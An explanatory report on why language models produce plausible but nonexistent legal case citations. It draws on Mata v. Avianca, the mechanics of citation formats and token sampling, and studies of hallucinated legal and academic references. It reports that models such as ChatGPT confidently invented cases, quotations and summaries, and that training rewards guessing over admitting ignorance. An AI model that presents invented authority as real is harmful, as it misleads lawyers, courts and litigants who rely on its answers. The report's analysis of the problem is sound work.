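# Why language models generate plausible but nonexistent case citations

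## What a case citation is and how a language model writes one

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When asked for legal authority, meaning earlier court decisions that support an argument, they sometimes cite a case that no court decided. The answer usually looks right because it names two parties, gives a volume, page, court and year, and may include a supposed quotation from the opinion. Researchers call any plausible false statement by a model a hallucination. A fabricated citation is a hallucination that cites a nonexistent case or pairs one case's name with another's volume and page.

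The problem became widely known in 2023 through *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing opinions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of rulings in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported that it held 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reported 2,203 from the same database in October, 1,264 of them from 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools. The database covers only what judges noticed and wrote about, so its count is a minimum for the number of bad filings, and it can't show how often any model fabricates material.

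### The parts of a citation

American case citations follow a template. Suffolk University's *Bluebook Guide for Law Students* prints it as "Party Name v. Party Name, Volume Reporter Page (Court Year)". A real example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co.* (1996), which lawyers cite like this:

Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co., 516 U.S. 217 (1996)

The case arose after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight KE007 over the Sea of Japan. Two relatives of a passenger sued the airline, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that they could not recover damages for the loss of her companionship.

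The citation begins with one name for each side. The next part, 516 U.S. 217, shows where the case is published. "U.S." stands for *United States Reports*, the Supreme Court's own reporter, and a reporter is a numbered series of volumes containing court opinions. The opinion is in volume 516, and the report of the case starts on page 217. The citation ends with the year of the decision.

A reader can find the case from the address alone, and often from the names alone. This redundancy helps anyone who checks a citation, but it also means the names and the address can come from different cases. The parts also constrain one another. For example, volume 516 covers the Court's term that began in October 1995, so a citation pairing 516 U.S. with 2008 would be clearly wrong.

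Some citations must also name the court. *United States Reports* carries only Supreme Court cases, so the reporter identifies the court. F.3d, the *Federal Reporter, Third Series*, carries opinions from all the federal appeals courts, so the writer must add an abbreviation for the court. For example, when the Korean Air Lines dispute went back to the Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, its 1996 decision in *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co., Ltd.* appeared at 92 F.3d 126 (2d Cir. 1996). An earlier appeals ruling in the dispute is at 43 F.3d 18, and the Supreme Court's opinion also appears in a commercial reporter at 116 S. Ct. 629, so there are at least four correct citations for the same pair of parties.

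A pincite is the exact page the writer relies on. *The Indigo Book*, a citation manual, requires one wherever a writer refers to a specific point in a case. In a later airline suit, the U.S. Department of Justice cited "516 U.S. 217, 230 (1996)" for a phrase about uniformity in the law of air travel. The case begins on page 217, and the phrase is on page 230.

Many decisions have not reached a numbered volume, and some never will. Westlaw, a subscription research service, gives these its own identifiers, as citeblog's *Where U.S. Judges Find the Law* (2026) explains. A Westlaw number has a year, the letters WL and a serial number, as in 2019 WL 1396975. Citations to a specific page use a starred page number, such as "at *3". A reader can't work out the serial number from the parties, the court or the subject.

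### From text to tokens to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, numbers, or parts of them. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname like Zicherman breaks into several. Some models split numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 516 is a single token, while others make each digit a separate token.

Given the text so far, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, which typically runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If z(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

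p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. The software around the model then draws one token according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A low temperature favors the likeliest token more strongly. Suppose that at T = 1 the token "U.S." has probability 0.90 and "F.3d" has 0.08, odds of about 11 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds rise to about 127 to 1, and as T approaches zero the software simply takes the top token every time. Researchers can read such probabilities directly in models that they run themselves. Demir, for example, scored a small open model on legal multiple-choice questions by the probability that it gave to each option's letter.

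The scores depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. The first stage, pretraining, uses a very large body of text, which for most models includes court opinions and web pages that cite them. At each position the model assigns probabilities to the next token, and training penalizes it by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.90 and about 2.5 when p is 0.08. Small adjustments to the weights reduce the average penalty. The penalty measures only fit to the text, so it is calculated the same way for a citation in a judicial opinion and an invented one in a novel. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions.

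Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample answers, on ratings of its answers by people or other models, and on rewards for completing tasks. This can greatly change the probabilities, including the probability of abstention, which means saying "I don't know" or declining to name a case. The model still writes one token at a time, including the long reasoning that many current models produce before the answer.

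A model that answers from its weights alone is answering closed-book. Many products now add search. The software queries a database or the web and places the results in the text that the model continues. Those results may include the correct citation, which the model can then copy. Other tools check citations after the draft is finished and, like search, rely on a record of cases outside the model. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind the case database CourtListener, that compare a finished draft with court records.

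### One citation, step by step

Suppose a closed-book model is drafting a paragraph on airline liability and has just written "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co.," including the comma. The probabilities below are invented. For simplicity, each volume, reporter, page and year counts as one token, and the brackets have probability 1.

| Text so far ends with | Likeliest next tokens |
|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines Co., | 516 (0.62), 43 (0.14), 92 (0.06), all others (0.18) |
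| Co., 516 | U.S. (0.90), F.3d (0.08), all others (0.02) |
| 516 U.S. | 217 (0.55), 230 (0.10), all others (0.35) |
| 516 U.S. 217 ( | 1996 (0.80), 1995 (0.12), all others (0.08) |

The probability of the whole citation is the product of the probabilities at each step, 0.62 × 0.90 × 0.55 × 0.80, or about 0.25. The right token is the most probable one at every step, so software that always took the top token would return the right citation every time. Software that sampled at T = 1 would return it about once in four attempts.

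Some of the other attempts produce a real citation, and the rest fail in different ways. If the model draws 43, it may well continue to 43 F.3d 18, the real citation for the earlier appeals ruling. If it draws 230, it puts the pincite where the first page belongs. In about 5 attempts in 100 (0.62 × 0.08), it writes "516 F.3d", which is a real volume of appeals court opinions from 2008, none of them called Zicherman. The model then has to supply a page, a court and a year, and the tokens that best fit the text so far are a plausible page number, an appeals court and "2008". The finished citation is fabricated, even though each choice was reasonable given the one before it.

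The model never looks up a list of cases while writing a citation. It performs the same computation at every step whether or not the case exists, and neither the weights nor the sampling software contains a test for existence. This may not matter for a famous case, because training has put nearly all the probability on the right tokens and the model can reproduce the citation from memory. For an obscure case, the probability may be spread almost evenly across many volume and page numbers, but the software still selects one.

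### What can go wrong with a citation

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the citation errors in court filings into five types. In the first, the cited case doesn't exist. For example, a plaintiff in Nevada who had no lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no decision. Another type is the mismatched citation, which combines the name of one case with the address of another. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* at 2019 WL 1396975, but that number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York case decided a day after the date in the lawyer's citation.

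The remaining types involve a real case at its correct address. The pincite may be wrong, so that the cited page does not support the point. The quotation may be wrong. One litigant attributed a sentence about courts' power "to police themselves" to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a well-known Supreme Court decision that does not contain it. Or the filing may misrepresent the holding, which is what the court decided. One brief cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a Pennsylvania case, for a rule about proving the exact words of a defamatory statement, but the opinion does not discuss that subject. One citation can have several of these faults.

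The same three researchers note in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup exposes a nonexistent case or a mismatched name. Catching the other types of error requires the text of the opinion. Here, "fabricated citation" means only a nonexistent or mismatched citation, the two types Liu and colleagues counted when they measured how often ChatGPT models hallucinate.

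This report also covers false quotations, meaning words in quotation marks that the cited opinion does not contain, whether or not the case is real. They have become a common form of the problem, according to *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a ruling of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The court listed 16 fabricated quotations in a single brief, 15 of them attributed to court opinions. One, attributed to the Supreme Court with a pincite, read "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices". The report covers wrong pincites and misstated holdings only where they bear on how a model invents a case or a quotation.

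### Six explanations

Researchers and commentators have offered six main explanations for why models fabricate citations and quotations:

- Citations follow such a regular format that a model can learn the form without learning the cases.
- Most cases appear so seldom in the training text that the weights retain little about any one of them.
- A model that fits its training text well must, on statistical grounds, make some errors about facts that the text mentions rarely.
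- Training and testing reward an answer over an admission of ignorance, so guessing pays.
- Something inside the model does distinguish familiar cases from unfamiliar ones, but the signal often fails to stop the answer.
- The model writes from left to right, so that an early token, such as a party's name or an opening quotation mark, commits it to supplying the rest.

Several of these causes can operate at once, and some may turn out to be the same cause described at two levels. They differ most in the remedies they imply. If rewards are to blame, developers can change them and still have a model that predicts the next token. If the problem comes from fitting a model to text at all, changing the rewards can only hide it. In the Fletcher ruling, Elrod wrote that the problem "has no end in sight", because the tendency to fabricate comes from the training and structure of the programs. But Charlotin,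 who has probably read more of these rulings than anyone, told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue" and to some extent fixable. Who is right depends on which of the six causes are inherent in next-token prediction and which come from how developers currently train and deploy the models.

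## Regular citation formats as the cause

The first of the six explanations is that American case citations follow one pattern across millions of documents, and that each part of a citation helps predict the others. A model trained on enough citations can generate a new one from the pattern alone, much as someone who has seen many phone numbers can make one up with a real area code.

Mik (2024), a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, makes a general version of this argument in *Caveat Lector*, writing that models work "at the level of word distributions, not at the level of verified facts". In Mik's account, training teaches a model to continue text fluently without requiring it to evaluate whether the text is true, so hallucinations result. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who used ChatGPT in *Mata v. Avianca*, came to much the same conclusion. Schwartz told the court that the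 chatbot had been "simply responding to language prompts without regard for the truth". Judge P. Kevin Castel quoted this statement in the June 2023 ruling, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*.

The strongest argument for this view is that the training text contains far more examples of the citation format than of any one case's citation. A model can learn how volume, reporter, court and year go together from every citation, but it can learn where to find *Zicherman* only from citations to that case.

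### How the parts predict one another

The tightest link is between volume and year. F.3d, the appeals courts' reporter, ran to 999 volumes between 1993 and 2021, or about 36 a year. A rough rule for the year of volume V is therefore

year ≈ 1993 + V/36.

The fake citations in *Mata* used five F.3d volumes: 92, 174, 516, 772 and 925. The rule for estimating a volume's year from its number gives 1996, 1998, 2007, 2014 and 2019. Real cases in those volumes date from 1996, 1999, 2008, 2014 and 2019.

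A model doesn't need such a rule, because the training text pairs most volumes with their years many times, but at least one model does this kind of arithmetic inside citations. Researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. A component that helps the model add numbers ending in 6 and 9 became active and pushed it toward a year ending in 5, the correct digit, since the volume came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the component for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

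The reporter named in a citation narrows down the court and the period. F. Supp. 2d, the *Federal Supplement, Second Series*, contains federal trial court decisions from 1997 to 2014, and B.R., the *Bankruptcy Reporter*, contains bankruptcy decisions. Some identifiers also include dates. One of the fake cases was "Shaboon v. Egyptair, 2013 IL App (1st) 111279-U". In the Illinois courts' citation system, that identifier refers to an unpublished 2013 decision by the first district of the state appeals court, in an appeal filed in 2011 (the first "11" in 111279).

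Even Westlaw numbers, which look random, seem to rise through the year. *Opinion & Order* (2019), from an unrelated case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, is dated September 30 and numbered 2019 WL 4784950. If Westlaw assigns numbers at a steady rate, it assigns about 17,500 a day. The fake *Martinez v. Delta Airlines* was dated September 25 and numbered 2019 WL 4639462, which at that rate matches a date about three days earlier. This is a single comparison, so the close fit may be luck.

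The subject of a dispute also predicts the parties. Schwartz asked ChatGPT about an international air treaty and an airline's bankruptcy. All nine cases that Castel later ordered the lawyers to produce have an airline or an air crash in the name.

A case's court, year and subject together suggest which judge wrote the opinion. eDiscovery Today's *Craig Ball Got ChatGPT* (2025) describes how the lawyer Craig Ball asked ChatGPT about eight cases that a federal judge in Wyoming had been unable to find. ChatGPT summarized them anyway. For one, supposedly from 2006, it named a longtime judge of that court as the most likely author "given the year and the subject matter". A chatbot's stated reason is weak evidence of what it computed, but these regularities make this kind of guess possible.

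### The fake citations in *Mata v. Avianca*

Castel checked what was on the pages ChatGPT cited. The table below covers the nine fabricated citations for which the rulings identify what is there. *Varghese*, *Miller* and *Petersen* come from the lawyers' filing. The other six come from the text of the *Varghese* opinion, which ChatGPT also invented. F.2d is the series before F.3d, and D.D.C. is the federal trial court in Washington, D.C.

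| Citation as given | What is at that page | Same year? | Same court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | J.D. v. Azar, 925 F.3d 1291 (D.C. Cir. 2019) | Yes | No |
| Miller v. United Airlines, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | Greenleaf v. Garlock, 174 F.3d 352 (3d Cir. 1999) | Yes | No |
| Petersen v. Iran Air, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | United States v. ISS Marine Services, starting on the same page (D.D.C. 2012) | Yes | Yes |
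| Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp., 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | Gibbs v. Maxwell House, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | Yes | Yes |
| Gen. Wire Spring Co. v. O'Neal Steel, 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | United States v. Clerkley, 556 F.2d 709 (4th Cir. 1977) | Yes | No |
| Hyatt v. N. Cent. Airlines, 92 F.3d 1074 (11th Cir. 1996) | Two brief Eleventh Circuit orders | Not stated | Yes |
| Zaunbrecher v. Transocean, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | Witt v. Metropolitan Life, 772 F.3d 1269 (11th Cir. 2014) | Yes | Yes |
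| Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | Miccosukee Tribe v. United States, 516 F.3d 1235 (11th Cir. 2008) | Yes | Yes |
| In re BDC 56 LLC, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | In re 652 West 160th LLC, starting on page 455 (Bankr. S.D.N.Y. 2005) | Yes | No |

The year is right in all eight rows where Castel gives one. For the ninth row, the rough rule above gives 1996, the same year as in ChatGPT's citation.

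Only five of the nine citations name the court that decided the case actually found at that location. ChatGPT attributed five of these cases to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and all of those citations except *Varghese* lead to real Eleventh Circuit decisions. *Order to Show Cause* (Castel, 2023) noted three of these matches a month before the ruling. Thirteen federal appeals courts publish in these volumes. If each filled an equal share of the pages, at least four matches in five would happen by chance about once in 6,000 tries.

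The page numbers suggest how ChatGPT did this. The real Eleventh Circuit decisions in the table all appear after page 1,000 of their volumes. The three Second and Third Circuit decisions that Castel names in discussing the fake opinions start before page 400, although at least two Second Circuit decisions cited elsewhere in the ruling start later, on pages 647 and 1043. If this pattern holds generally, a model could learn that high page numbers often go with the Eleventh Circuit without memorizing any Eleventh Circuit case. That would also explain why the *Varghese* citation leads to a D.C. Circuit decision, which starts on page 1291, in the same part of the volume.

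The docket numbers, which courts assign when a case is filed, follow the same pattern. ChatGPT gave *Varghese* the number 18-13694, *Miller* 98-7926 and *Petersen* 10-0542. The first two digits are the filing year, which in each case is one or two years before the supposed decision. All three numbers belong to real cases in the right court, but with other parties. ChatGPT also gave *Petersen* an identifier from Lexis, Westlaw's main competitor, which leads to a criminal case in Michigan. The two citations for *Petersen* therefore point to different cases in different courts, although both are from 2012.

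### Two kinds of partial memory

Some of the names and numbers seem to be related to real cases in ways that the patterns above don't explain, which suggests that ChatGPT had learned more than the format.

The case name *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.* is invented, but its citation, 738 F.2d 1153, is the first page of a real opinion, *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. ChatGPT's training data may have included many citations to *Gibbs*, and the model may have reproduced the volume and page number without the name. The citation for *Petersen* also points to the first page of a real opinion, but both matches could be chance. If the average opinion is ten pages long, about one page in ten is a first page, and nine random citations would include two or more first pages about 23 percent of the time. Counting *Hyatt*, whose cited page contains two short orders, there are three matches, and chance would produce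 three or more about 5 percent of the time.

*Zicherman* and *In re BDC 56* are harder to attribute to chance, because both the names and the volume numbers are real. ChatGPT kept 516, the Supreme Court's volume number for *Zicherman*, but wrote "F.3d" instead of "U.S.", the same error as in the earlier worked example. The rest of the citation fits the wrong reporter, with an appeals court instead of the Supreme Court and 2008 instead of 1996. The real *In re BDC 56* is a 2003 Second Circuit decision at 330 F.3d 111. ChatGPT kept 330 but moved the case to the *Bankruptcy Reporter*, and changed the court to a bankruptcy court and the year to 2005, which is correct for volume 330 of that reporter. A volume picked at random from F.3d would be 516 about one time in a thousand, so two coincidences of this kind are very unlikely.

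*Ehrlich v. American Airlines* may be a third example. The lawyers' filing cited it as a 2003 decision of a New Jersey appeals court, at 360 N.J. Super. 360. The Second Circuit's *Ehrlich v. American Airlines, Inc.* (2004) is at 360 F.3d 366, so the volume number is again the same. But Castel did not list *Ehrlich* among the fakes or describe what is at the New Jersey citation.

This reading is an inference from a few citations by one 2023 model, and the rulings don't show the model's internal probabilities. If the reading is right, ChatGPT had retained fragments of real cases and used the citation format to fill in the rest. The pure form of the view differs in holding that the model retained no cases at all.

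*NitiBench+* (2026) reports a much larger count, from Thai law, that also separates invented laws from invented section numbers. In its test, 33 models answered questions from memory and cited sections of Thai statutes. Of 19,815 citations to sections that don't exist, 16,209, or 82 percent, named a law that is not in the statute book. The other 3,606 named a real law but a section it doesn't have. Two models from one family, Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, produced most of the invented laws, so the 82 percent may not hold for the other models. The count also leaves out wrong section numbers that happen to exist, which are the closest parallel to *Holliday*.

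### Why a correct form proves nothing

The page number on which an opinion begins depends on the length of everything the publisher put before it in the volume, not on the parties or the subject. Suppose an F.3d volume has 1,400 pages and one page in ten begins an opinion. A model that knows the year of a case but doesn't remember its volume or page would still have to choose among about 5,000 first pages in about 36 volumes. Knowing the court would shorten the list, perhaps to a few hundred, but the model would still need to remember the particular case to choose the right page.

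A wrongly guessed citation rarely looks wrong, because almost every page in a reporter belongs to some opinion. The consultancy Midwest Frontier AI quotes a 2023 opinion, *Ex parte Lee*, in which a Texas appeals court found that three cases cited as published did not exist. All three citations led to the middle of unrelated cases, two of them from Missouri, which shares a reporter with Texas and three other states. The court suspected that AI had produced the citations but had no proof.

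For a reader with no database, the question is how much a well-formed citation should raise confidence that the case is real. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing the form = odds before × P(well-formed | real) / P(well-formed | invented).

When careless people invented citations by hand, they may often have got the form wrong, so good form was some evidence of a real case. A language model almost always gets the form right, whether or not the case exists, so good form is now very weak evidence. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example from a legal model trained with a reward for producing citations. The number of citation patterns per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. On one set of 84 questions, a program found 12 case names in the trained model's answers, and all 12 passed an automatic check of their form. One was "Bowers v. Hardy", which looks like a garbled version of *Bowers v. Hardwick*,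 a famous Supreme Court case. Another, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times. The researchers did not count the 12 as fabrications, because that would require searching a case database.

This also affects how to interpret tests of citation checkers. Liu and colleagues made nonexistent citations for their benchmark by changing the volume, reporter or page to implausible values. A checker could catch some of those from the form alone, but not *Varghese*, because volume 925 of F.3d is from 2019 and has a page 1339.

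### What the format doesn't explain

Regular citation formats explain why fabricated citations look right much better than they explain why the model writes one at all. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that a bankruptcy extends the treaty's time limit for suing. ChatGPT discussed the law in general terms and cited no cases. It produced the fake cases later, after requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases". ChatGPT had learned the same citation format throughout, so the format can't account for the difference. ChatGPT could also have answered the later requests by saying that it knew of no such case.

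A base model is probably most likely to follow "courts have held" with a citation, because lawyers who write those words nearly always cite a case next and "I don't know" is rare in the text it learns from. But then the cause is what people tend to write after certain words, which is broader than the format of citations. This explanation also doesn't cover post-training, which can make "I don't know" a likely answer.

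The regular format of citations also cannot explain why some models cite nonexistent sections far more often than others. In the Thai test, every model cited the same statutes in the same format. Yet *NitiBench+* reports that within one group of models of the same size, the share of cited sections that did not exist ranged from 2.0 to 23.8 percent.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, varied the format of academic references, not case citations. They had nine models generate roughly 108,000 references from memory in eight citation styles, such as APA and Chicago. Error rates for any part of a reference differed by less than 4 percentage points between styles, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is weaker evidence against the format view than it seems, because all eight styles are regular and the experiment had no irregular format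 for comparison. The models also had to put every answer into the same five labeled fields, so they may never have written out a reference in the assigned style.

Chen and colleagues compared how often nine models got each part of a reference right. When asked for fifteen references at a time, the best model got the authors right in 13 percent of them, the title in 40 percent, the year in 41 percent, and the DOI, a string of characters that identifies a paper online, in 54 percent. Most of the other models got the DOI right in 17 to 30 percent. A DOI is about as arbitrary as a page number, so a model that relied on format alone would almost never get one right. Chen and colleagues think the best model had memorized an unusually large number of DOIs.

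ChatGPT also sometimes reproduced arbitrary numbers correctly. The fake *Varghese* opinion cites at least six real cases with the correct name, volume and page, alongside the six fabricated citations in the table. Three are Supreme Court decisions, including *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, 525 U.S. 155 (1999), a leading case on the same air treaties. The others are appeals court rulings in bankruptcy matters. ChatGPT misused all six cases and assigned one of the bankruptcy rulings to the wrong court. The correct and fabricated citations have the same format and come from the same model in the same document, so they probably differ because ChatGPT had memorized more about some cases than others.

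## Thin memory of individual cases as the cause

The fake *Varghese* opinion cited *El Al v. Tseng* correctly and *Zicherman* wrongly, although both are Supreme Court decisions about international air travel. The thin-memory view explains such differences by how often a citation appears in the model's training text. A model can recall a citation that appears often, but most cases appear only a few times, so it has little to recall about them. *Hallucinating Law* (2024), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, suggests that models may do better on prominent cases because other documents cite and discuss those cases more.

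### Repetition and recall

Each time the training text contains "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co., 516 U.S. 217", training adjusts the weights so that 516 becomes slightly more probable after the name. Later training on other text can undo one such adjustment, but hundreds of them can give 516 most of the probability. The opinion itself may contribute little, because the court writes it before the publisher assigns a volume and page. A model probably learns these numbers mainly from later opinions, briefs and articles that cite the case.

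A language model has a great many cases to learn. F.3d alone holds about 140,000 opinions, on the previous section's assumptions about page counts, and it is only one of many reporters. In a closed collection, opinions receive as many citations on average as they make. Suppose each F.3d opinion cites 20 others in the series, and the most cited 1 percent receive half the total. Those 1,400 leading cases would average 1,000 citations each, and the rest would average about ten. The 20 and the one-half are invented, but any very uneven split leaves the typical case far below the average.

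Obscure court opinions are probably in the training text. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) says that developers have trained language models on the raw text of American case law, which is in the public domain. The thin-memory view depends on how often each case appears in the training text, but the developers of the best-known models have not published these counts. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as the rank of the court or the number of later works that cite a case or paper.

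### Questions about 15,000 real cases

Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 cases each from the Supreme Court, the federal appeals courts and the federal district (trial) courts. They wrote 14 kinds of question, from whether a case exists to what it held, and sent more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. All four models are from 2023, so the results are out of date.

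The researchers could check answers to nine kinds of question against databases, and on these the hallucination rate ranged from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2. Stanford HAI gives a range of 69 to 88 percent because its article describes an earlier version of the study, without GPT-4. The questions named real cases, so these rates don't measure how often a model invents a case when a lawyer asks for authority.

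One question comes close to that situation. It gave a case's name and asked for its citation, so a wrong answer was a fabricated citation of the mismatched kind. The table shows the hallucination rates for prompts that included three example questions with answers.

| Model | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 92% | 94% |
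| PaLM 2 | 83% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Llama 2 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Three of the models did worse on the lower courts, as the thin-memory view predicts, but GPT-4 did better on them. The researchers counted an abstention as a non-hallucination, so GPT-4 may have declined more often when the case was obscure. But they also say that abstentions were generally rare, so this explanation is uncertain. Without the three examples, GPT-4's rates were 62, 73 and 61 percent, with no clear trend.

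When Dahl and colleagues pooled all the checkable questions and all four models, hallucinations were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for the district courts. Some of that difference comes from the questions themselves. One question gave a case's citation and asked which court had decided it. The models made almost no errors on Supreme Court cases, where the reporter named in the citation identifies the court. For the other levels, a model had to choose among 13 appeals courts or 94 district courts. GPT-4 was wrong 49 percent of the time on the appeals courts and 83 percent of the time on the district courts. That is much better than random guessing, but random guessing would also be wrong more often on the district courts because there are more of them.

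Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court cases by PageRank, a score that rises when many cases, especially much-cited ones, cite a case. Hallucinations became less common as the score rose, and for every model except Llama 2, the rate dropped sharply among roughly the top tenth of cases. This is the study's best evidence for the thin-memory view, because the cases all share the same court and reporter, so differences in either can't explain the pattern.

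The models also did best on Supreme Court cases from the later twentieth century and worst on the oldest and newest ones. Thin memory could explain the poor results on the newest cases, which have had little time to collect citations. The results for the appeals courts are harder to explain this way. The models did relatively well on the influential Second, Third and Ninth Circuits but worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers often consider the most influential. A court's influence may be a poor guide to how often its cases appear in training text, but nobody can check this without counts of those appearances.

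### Citation counts and academic references

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) used a paper's citation count to approximate how often it appears in training data. He asked GPT-4.1, without search, to suggest five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics, then checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

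Niimi then compared 81 of the references that matched real papers with the correct versions, using a similarity score on which 1 means practically identical. The score is forgiving, since a reference with invented co-authors, journal, volume and pages still got 0.80. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75), along the line

similarity ≈ 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations).

A tenfold rise in citations was therefore associated with an increase of about 0.20, whether the count rose from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

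Niimi reports two citation thresholds. The lower, about 90, is where an S-shaped curve fitted to the data is halfway between the lowest and highest similarity. The higher, about 1,200, is the smallest citation count in the group of nearly perfect references. Niimi describes it as the point beyond which GPT-4.1 reproduces references almost word for word, but some of the paper's own examples contradict this. A high citation count made accurate recall likely, yet GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year, publication, volume and pages for a paper with 12,218 citations.

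Among the 68 partly wrong references, the relationship between citation count and accuracy varied by part of the reference. Titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journals were mostly wrong below about 1,000 citations. Volumes and pages were unreliable even for highly cited papers, and the accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count (r = 0.04). Niimi's explanation is that titles and lead authors appear in many kinds of text, while volumes and pages rarely appear outside reference lists. GPT-4.1 may have based the year on when research on the topic was most active.

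Some errors involved works that GPT-4.1 had probably seen very often. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published two famous papers with nearly the same title, "Generative adversarial nets" and "Generative adversarial networks". GPT-4.1 credited the group with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which reads like a mixture of those papers and later surveys. Repeating each title more often would not necessarily prevent this, because the same opening words can lead to either title.

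Newer models that can search show a similar pattern. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and lead authors of 931 papers and asked for full references. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, which the researchers take as evidence that the models still relied heavily on memory. Memory can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7 percent for those from 2025 to 34.6 percent for those from 2026, even though its training data ended before either group appeared. This drop probably reflects how much of the recent literature the search tools could find.

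### What carries over to case law

Niimi expects the same pattern for legal precedents but did not test it. The general relation between repetition and recall probably carries over, since training works the same way on both kinds of text and Dahl and colleagues found a similar relation among Supreme Court cases. The thresholds of 90 and 1,200 do not carry over, because they are Google Scholar citation counts from October 2025, not counts of occurrences in GPT-4.1's training text, and a model trained on different text would have different thresholds.

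A model may also learn the parts of a case citation in a different order from those of a scientific citation. Legal writers normally give the volume, reporter and page when they first cite a case, while people often mention a scientific paper by its title or lead author alone. The numbers in a case citation may therefore be easier to learn than those in a paper's. The year is easier to get right, because it follows from the volume.

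Case names are poorer cues than titles. Thousands of cases have "United States" as a party, large companies appear in many suits, and one dispute can produce several decisions under the same name, as *Zicherman* did. Errors like the Goodfellow reference may therefore be more common in law.

Niimi's request was also easier than many legal ones. GPT-4.1 could choose any paper on a broad topic, and it mostly chose well-known ones, with a median of 818 citations. A lawyer may need a decision from a particular court on a narrow point, and can't use a famous case about something else instead. The proportion of invented references, 17 in 100, may therefore understate the rate for such requests.

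A model can learn a good deal of law without memorizing the cases behind it. In *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, Arvin (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from court opinions and asked it to choose which of five holdings completed each one. It scored 0.744, where 1 is perfect. When Arvin replaced the case names and citations with fictitious ones, the score fell only to 0.728. The rest of each passage stayed nearly the same, so GPT-4o may still have memorized some of the wording. If the result holds up, it helps explain why fabricated cases can support sensible legal points, since the model may have learned a rule from hundreds of opinions and be unable to name any of them.

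### Distorted or invented references

If thin memory is the cause, many false references should be altered versions of real ones. Two 2026 studies of academic references seem to disagree on whether they are. Naser (2026) concludes in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* that the main mechanism is "not invention but distortion". Ansari (2026) concludes in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* that models "default to invention, not corruption".

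Naser collected 69,557 references from ten models and looked for each one in three databases. Naser scored the closest match from 0 to 100, with up to 60 points for the title and up to 20 each for the authors and year, and counted the 42 percent of references that scored below 80 as hallucinated. Of these, 58.3 percent were "probable real" papers scoring 65 to 79, 31 percent were "near misses" scoring 50 to 64, 4.7 percent scored from 30 to 49, and 6 percent were outright fabrications scoring below 30.

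The largest group consists mostly of real papers. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of them, and the model found 71. Counting the whole group as real would cut the overall hallucination rate from 42 to about 17 percent. About three-quarters of the remaining false references would be near misses, and about one in seven outright fabrications.

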